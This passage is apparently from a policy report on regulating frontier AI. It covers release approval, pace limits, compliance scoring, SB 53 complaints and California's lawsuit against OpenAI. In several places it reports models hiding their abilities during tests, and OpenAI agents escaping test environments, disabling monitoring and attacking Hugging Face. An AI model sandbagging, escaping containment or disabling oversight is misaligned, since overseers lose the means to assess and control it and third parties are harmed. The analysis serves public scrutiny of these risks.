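Opponents worry that regulators will be too slow. If six companies each released a major model every two months, the government would have to review 36 a year. If each review took 30 days, about three would be under way at any time. Three teams of 20 people could do that, so hiring enough reviewers is less of a problem than hiring ones with the right skills. There was the same worry about the EU's AI Office.

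Delays also carry safety risks. A model that finds software flaws can help defenders repair them, so holding it back leaves those flaws open for longer. Early access for trusted partners, as in the June order, reduces this risk but excludes organisations that aren't on the government's list.

#### Captured regulators

A regulator can also come to depend on the companies it regulates. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work for the 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would rely on independent organisations instead of developers' staff, but those organisations could have the same conflicts of interest as the auditors discussed earlier, especially if developers choose and pay them.

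An administration could also misuse an approval power to delay a company it dislikes or reward one that supports it. O'Brien reported that some of Trump's allies blamed Anthropic and its chief executive for the need for more government scrutiny, which makes it harder to rule out political motives for such decisions. The risk of favouritism is also an argument against the current informal system, in which officials can influence releases without published criteria. A law with clear standards and a right of appeal would make favouritism easier to challenge.

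#### Weak tests

Regulators can only use tests as informative as the science allows. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and some can hide their abilities when told to. If regulators approve a model because it did badly on a test of dangerous abilities, the public may trust the model more than the evidence justifies. But rejecting every model with an ambiguous result might block nearly all models, since leading ones already score above experts on some biology tests.

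But companies use the same weak tests when they decide for themselves, and they have more to gain from interpreting the results favourably. Weak tests are a better argument against relying on a single score than against letting governments block a model. Regulators could also examine the company's safeguards, as the EU does, and approve a model only for certain customers or uses.

#### Competition with China

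Another objection is that requiring approval would hold back American companies while Chinese ones carried on. The size of this effect depends on what the government delays. A 30-day review of a finished model postpones sales, but the company can keep doing research and use the model internally unless the law prevents it. Companies have also voluntarily accepted longer delays, such as Anthropic's latest, which is at least six weeks.

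Since 2023, China has required many public AI services to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, although officials have focused heavily on political content. An American approval system would do little about the dangers of a Chinese model that anyone can download, but it could prevent an American model from creating the same dangers sooner.

Amodei rejects a complete halt to AI development partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He still favours legal limits on the pace of development, and he wants the United States to combine them with export controls and to seek cooperation with China on safety.

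#### Risks before release

The most serious weakness of release approval is that it comes too late for some dangers, such as the theft of an unreleased model or an attack like the one on Hugging Face. In its letter to the Senate, the coalition therefore asked for more examination before internal use as well, which the SAFE AI Act would require.

Even that might not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened during a test of hacking ability. A government evaluator would need to run similar tests and could make the same mistake. Rules for safe testing have to apply before the tests that decide whether a model is safe to use, so a regulator also has to pay attention to training and early experiments.

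### Legal limits on pace

Several proposals would regulate how fast developers create more capable models. Amodei's five principles for legislation include speed limits on self-improvement and a broader effort to pace frontier AI development. Microsoft proposes limits on autonomous AI research that would tighten as models became more capable and worked with less human direction. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools to control the pace of AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The office was promoting a more modest bill, under which CAISI would monitor self-improvement.

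The SAFE AI Act would turn such limits into law. It would let CAISI make companies set and follow "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", limit the inputs to frontier model development, and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

A limit on capability growth would be hard to enforce with current measurements. METR's analyses of Anthropic's acceleration gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. If the legal limit were 1.5, the company could cite a figure below it and the regulator a figure above it.

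Regulators could check a limit on training compute more easily, but companies could compensate with better methods. In Anthropic's earlier example, compute and methods each contribute a threefold gain in a normal year, for a total of 9. Suppose a law allows compute only to double, while AI researchers help methods improve ninefold. The total is then

2 × 9 = 18,

or twice the normal yearly factor despite the limit. A rule that people must direct the research would address the cause more directly, but regulators would need access to the company to see whether employees were really making the decisions or just approving what the AI proposed.

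Anthropic's lobbying has not always matched the proposals of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating among legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the version of the FRONTIER Act at the time, and argued that it might make it harder to legally stop the release of a dangerous model than under existing law. Amodei published his call for speed limits the following month, but only as an early outline.

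## Evidence on compliance and enforcement

Whether governments need stronger powers depends partly on how well companies keep their existing commitments and what happens when they don't. Several groups of researchers have scored companies on this, but most grade what companies have written or disclosed, because outsiders can rarely observe how companies carry out their policies.

A developer with a better policy can have a worse compliance record. Suppose one developer promises ten weeks of attacks on its filter and stops after eight, while another promises "appropriate" testing and stops after three weeks. The first developer has the better policy and probably the safer filter, but it is also the only one that has clearly broken a promise. It would therefore rank above the second in a study of written policies but below it in a count of broken promises.

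### How companies score

The most detailed study of written policies is from December 2025. Stelling and colleagues graded 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria and explained each of the 780 scores. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the highest score any company received on each criterion would have reached 54%.

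| Part of the framework | Score from matching the best competitor on every criterion | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 75% | 20% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 54% | 21% |
| Identification: finding possible dangers | 47% | 16% |
| Analysis: setting limits and measuring against them | 39% | 17% |

The gap is widest for governance, where companies could borrow most from other industries. For example, seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, although internal audit is routine in banking. The low scores for analysis are easier to excuse because some of the necessary methods don't exist yet.

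The percentages depend heavily on the criteria used. Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit, conducted the study and took their criteria from a risk management framework that one of them, Siméon Campos, had helped to write. They scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and they caution that a company's practice may differ from its documents. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so its 34% score applies to a version no longer in force.

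Most of the frameworks also used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing, so the companies with the vaguest policies may have the fewest recorded violations.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments that the White House had obtained from 2023 onwards, using each company's public disclosures about its behaviour. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and the average was 53%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A company with good security would still score zero if it had disclosed nothing the researchers could credit, so the study measures openness about compliance more than compliance itself.

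The Seoul promise of 2024 is easier to check, because the companies agreed to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined the original 16. Stelling and colleagues counted 12 published frameworks in December 2025, so about 40% of the signatories had not published one ten months after the deadline. The published frameworks score low on defining risk tolerance, which suggests that few companies have kept the more important half of the promise, to say what risk would be intolerable. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025 alone, which suggests that the summits at least made such documents normal.

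The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies on both their policies and their practice. A panel of outside experts assigns the grades, using evidence that includes published documents, test results and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition, which covered eight companies, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers were all in the D range. The order resembles that of the other studies, but the grades depend on the experts' judgement and on how much a company chooses to reveal. The institute also campaigns for stricter regulation of AI. Because the overall grade combines policy and practice, a company that promises much and does little can receive the same C as one that does the reverse.

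### Late documents and changed rules

A missing document is the easiest breach for outsiders to prove, because they only need to check dates. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card, a short account of a model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, which the company denied. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and its model card six weeks later. Its safety framework was also late. xAI published a draft in February 2025 and planned to release a revised version within three months, but did not do so until August.

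None of these delays broke a law at the time. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model, so a three-week gap like Google's could now lead to a penalty. However, the timing of a report doesn't show whether the company ran the tests or whether they were good.

Companies can also avoid a breach by changing the rule, as Anthropic did when it narrowed its security standard in May 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that had their own threshold. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker or less specific without a clear justification. They point out that unless a company publishes a change log and its reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has learned something or lowered its standards. Anthropic publishes both, so its critics can describe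 its retreat from a pause precisely.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

A company can also reinterpret its rule without changing the text. This was the issue in an early test of SB 53, described in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 10 February 2026). OpenAI had just released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated "High" for cyberattack risk. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that this rating triggered safeguards under OpenAI's framework and that OpenAI had released the model without them. The safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

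OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It reads the framework as requiring these safeguards only when a model combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods), and it said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. Whether OpenAI complied therefore depends on both what the framework means and what the model could do.

OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report it released with the model. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found no ambiguity. The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. This argument is strong because OpenAI wrote the rule, chose the release date and gained from the narrower reading.

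OpenAI's evidence on autonomy was also indirect. The company acknowledged it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led the world on tests of autonomous work. This makes it harder to accept a confident finding that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the autonomy OpenAI's framework describes, though it doesn't prove the model had it.

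If the case reached a court, OpenAI might be liable even if it had honestly misread its own framework. SB 53 excuses false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but the penalty clause, California Business and Professions Code section 22757.15, has no such exception for a company that fails to follow its framework. A judge would have to decide what the framework required. An honest misreading might reduce the fine, which depends on how severe the violation was.

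Nolan reports that the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. As of 5 December 2026, ten months later, no outcome of the complaint had been publicly reported. The Midas Project couldn't take it to court because only the Attorney General can sue. The allegation therefore remains plausible but unproven, and other developers still don't know whether they may settle an ambiguity in their own favour on the day of a release.

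### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project's second allegation is less open to interpretation. In May 2026, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework, a document for regulators in which it promises to assess each new model in four categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI is to assign the model one of three risk tiers in each category, and the tiers determine the safeguards. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the safety reports for the next three releases, including GPT-6 Astra, did not mention the tiers.

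OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and said the new document explains how its practices correspond to legal requirements. For cyberattacks, the difference between the two documents may be mostly in their labels, because OpenAI publicly placed Astra at the highest level of the older framework. But the Midas Project points out that the older framework doesn't cover loss of control, and OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face that same summer.

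OpenAI could also argue that it assigned the tiers internally and never promised to publish them. That might answer the charge that it ignored its framework, but SB 53 separately requires a public summary of the risk assessments for each new model. If OpenAI did assess loss of control, a summary that omits the result is hard to defend.

The allegation shows how having two frameworks can make a company's compliance harder to check, because the company can cite whichever document fits unless a regulator insists on one. If a court found one violation in each of the three releases, the maximum fine would be $3 million. If it counted each missing category as a separate violation, the maximum would be $12 million.

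### What regulators have done

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has been the most active regulator so far, though his main case doesn't rest primarily on SB 53. *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (The Standard) reports that his office was already building an AI oversight team in February 2026 while it investigated xAI over sexualised images. In September the office opened a formal investigation into the attack on Hugging Face. At the end of that month it served a subpoena on OpenAI and said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Bonta said his team was "looking very closely" at Anthropic too (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

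On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI. The title page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites an unfair competition law, which covers any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice, and a public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights the whole community shares. Both laws are older and broader than SB 53, and they let the state challenge the attack itself, which the Office of Emergency Services had said fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. The state could still rely on SB 53 in the case, because a breach of another statute can count as an unlawful practice under the unfair competition law.

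The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment while assuring the public that it kept them under strict control. It says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports a further allegation, that OpenAI admitted to the state's investigators that it had lost control of agents in tests more than 80 times, but had made only 27 incidents public.

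If those numbers are right and describe comparable events, the public knew about roughly a third of the incidents. This is one of the few cases where we can compare a company's voluntary disclosures with what it told an authority under subpoena. But the figures come from one side of a lawsuit, and many of the 80 incidents may have been minor.

OpenAI's spokesman said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The complaint draws on some of OpenAI's publications, including an admission that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. If companies see a rival's disclosures used against it, they may disclose less. The state can reply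 that OpenAI's disclosures were incomplete, and that a company shouldn't escape liability by describing part of the problem.

No court has ruled on any of this yet, but Bonta sued quickly, about four months after the attack. The attack had a victim that could describe what happened, whereas the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex concerns a safeguard that may have been missing without visibly hurting anyone. SB 53 was written for the second kind of case, but it has not yet produced a public result in one.

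Other officials have also relied on general powers. Alabama issued its own subpoena in August (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), and a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). At least eight states had separately sued OpenAI over harm its chatbot allegedly caused to users, including children. In October, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) mentioned reports that the US Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate an inquiry into several developers.

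A voluntary promise can become binding through action by the US Federal Trade Commission. In 2012 the commission settled a case against Facebook for breaking privacy promises, and the settlement placed the company under a legal order. Facebook broke the order and had to pay $5 billion in 2019. The process took seven years and two rounds of misconduct, which is too slow for a danger that might arise within months.

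The EU's AI Office and New York's new office have had much less time to enforce their rules. The Commission has been able to fine AI developers only since 2 August 2026. It can begin a case by requesting documents without announcing the request, so outsiders may not hear of the case until a late stage. It may also move slowly, judging by its record under the Digital Services Act. It opened proceedings against the social network X under that law in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, €120 million, two years later. New York's law doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 no developer could have broken it.

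The shortage of people who understand frontier models affects regulators as well as auditors. Singer and colleagues report that one person who worked on *Trust but Verify*, the study of how to implement SB 53, has since joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI, and a third now works at California's Office of Emergency Services.

### Do the fines deter?

A fine deters a company that weighs only money if

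p × F > G,

where p is the chance that the company has to pay, F is the fine and G is what the company gains from the breach.

Larch's developer, with its $20 billion in annual revenue, cut ten weeks of testing to three. If the new model raises revenue by 5%, releasing it seven weeks early is worth

0.05 × $20 billion × 7/52 ≈ $135 million.

In the earlier example, the three states could collect at most $10 million, so the breach would be profitable even if the company were certain to be caught. The EU's maximum fine, about $600 million, would deter the company if the chance of paying it in full were above 135/600, or about 22%.

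Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $128,000 a minute.

| Penalty | Amount | Time Anthropic needed to take in that much |
|---|---|---|
| California's maximum for one violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| New York's or Illinois's maximum for a later violation | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| EU maximum, if annual turnover is $5.6 billion | $168 million | 22 hours |
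| EU maximum, if annual turnover is $68 billion | $2.04 billion | 11 days |

The two EU rows differ because the AI Act bases the fine on turnover in the preceding financial year. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, or about $5.6 billion a year, and a year later its annual rate was $68 billion. A company that grows twelvefold in a year therefore faces a maximum fine that is small relative to its current revenue. This gap narrows once growth slows, and the EU's fines are still much larger than the states'. But 3% is a ceiling, and the Commission has to keep fines proportionate.

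Restoring the $10 million maximum fine from the earlier draft of SB 53 would change little for a company of Anthropic's size, which takes in that much in revenue every 78 minutes.

The suit against OpenAI could cost more, depending on how the court counts. The maximum under the unfair competition law is only $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once, the penalty would be

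80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

But courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 per violation. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. Unlike a fixed fine, that remedy grows with the profit from a breach, although it may be hard to determine how much profit came from testing a model carelessly.

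A court order could matter more than any payment. Bonta has asked the court to make OpenAI stop the practices he considers dangerous, and a company that defies such an order can be held in contempt. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would slow its research in a way that a $1 million payment could not. The best argument for SB 53's small fines is that they were meant to support public scrutiny, not replace it. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, quotes Bonta comparing AI to cars and toys, and makers of those products usually worry more about recalls and lawsuits than about fines for paperwork.

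### Investors, customers and staff

Securities law may give a publicly traded company a stronger reason to be accurate than SB 53 does. Under American law, a company is liable to investors for a materially false statement in a share prospectus, even if it didn't intend to mislead them. Damages can reach what the investors paid, and Anthropic raised $81 billion. That may help explain why its clearest statement on automated research, that it had met its own threshold, appeared in an investor filing. But securities law protects people from losing money on shares, so a risk to the public that wouldn't affect the share price may not count as material. A company can also satisfy the law by disclosing a danger without reducing it.

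Customers have shown little sign of punishing developers for weaker commitments. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, and its third-quarter revenue was still about twelve times that of a year earlier. Revenue might have grown faster if it had kept the promise, but any loss was too small to see. This is unsurprising, because a customer benefits directly from a better model while the risk of a catastrophe falls on everyone. Customers have more reason to care about failures that could affect them, such as an agent that breaks into other companies' systems.

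Reputational pressure works best when the failure is visible and easy to fix. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI published technical reports, tightened its test environments and called for a stronger SB 53. Publicity had less effect in the case of the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint, where OpenAI defended its interpretation. Rankings may also improve companies' documents faster than their conduct, since a company can raise its score by publishing a better policy.

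Employees have more leverage, because they know what happens inside a company and are expensive to replace. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling superhuman AI. The leaders of that team left in May 2024, and one of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". After they left, *Fortune* reported that the team had never received the promised share. In the same month, public anger led OpenAI to drop contract terms that could strip departing staff of their shares if they criticised the company, but it still dissolved the team.

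Staff don't always push for caution. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Employees who own shares gain from fast growth. The most worried employees may be the first to resign, which leaves fewer people inside to object next time.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Developers may also have less reason to prepare for state enforcement if they expect the federal government to end it. Federal politicians have tried to limit state AI laws since before SB 53 existed. Pho reports that in 2024, eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening in the debate over SB 1047.

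In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of a large budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In September the Federal Communications Commission asked whether it could use its authority to override state AI laws. California Attorney General Bonta and 23 other attorneys general opposed the idea, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).

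In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The president can't cancel a state law by himself, so the order's effect depends on the courts, funding pressure and Congress.

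A court challenge to SB 53 could argue that it burdens trade between states or forces companies to speak. The second argument has some support from a 2024 case, in which a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated social media companies' free speech rights by making them report how they moderate certain kinds of content. The information SB 53 requires, about tests and safeguards, is more factual, and courts usually allow governments to require factual disclosures. But a company could object that describing a "catastrophic risk" is a matter of opinion.

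Supporters of a single federal rule have a reasonable case, because frontier models are sold nationally and fifty different sets of duties could cost companies a lot without making anyone safer. California accepted the same reasoning in SB 53, which bars its cities and counties from regulating frontier models. So far, however, conflicting rules have cost little because the three state laws are nearly identical. Overriding them before Congress has passed a replacement would leave the United States with no rules specific to frontier models. Bonta similarly warned in February against giving Congress sole authority, given its record of deadlock on data protection and AI.

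The politics have changed since the first attempts to override state laws. Republican attorneys general in Alabama and Pennsylvania joined the demands on OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face, and the three main federal bills of December 2026 would all leave stronger state laws in place. Even a successful override might not end cases like California's. The ban the Senate rejected exempted laws that treat AI like any other product, and laws against unfair competition and public nuisance would probably have qualified. A similar federal law could therefore abolish the duty to publish and follow a safety framework but still let states sue after something goes wrong.
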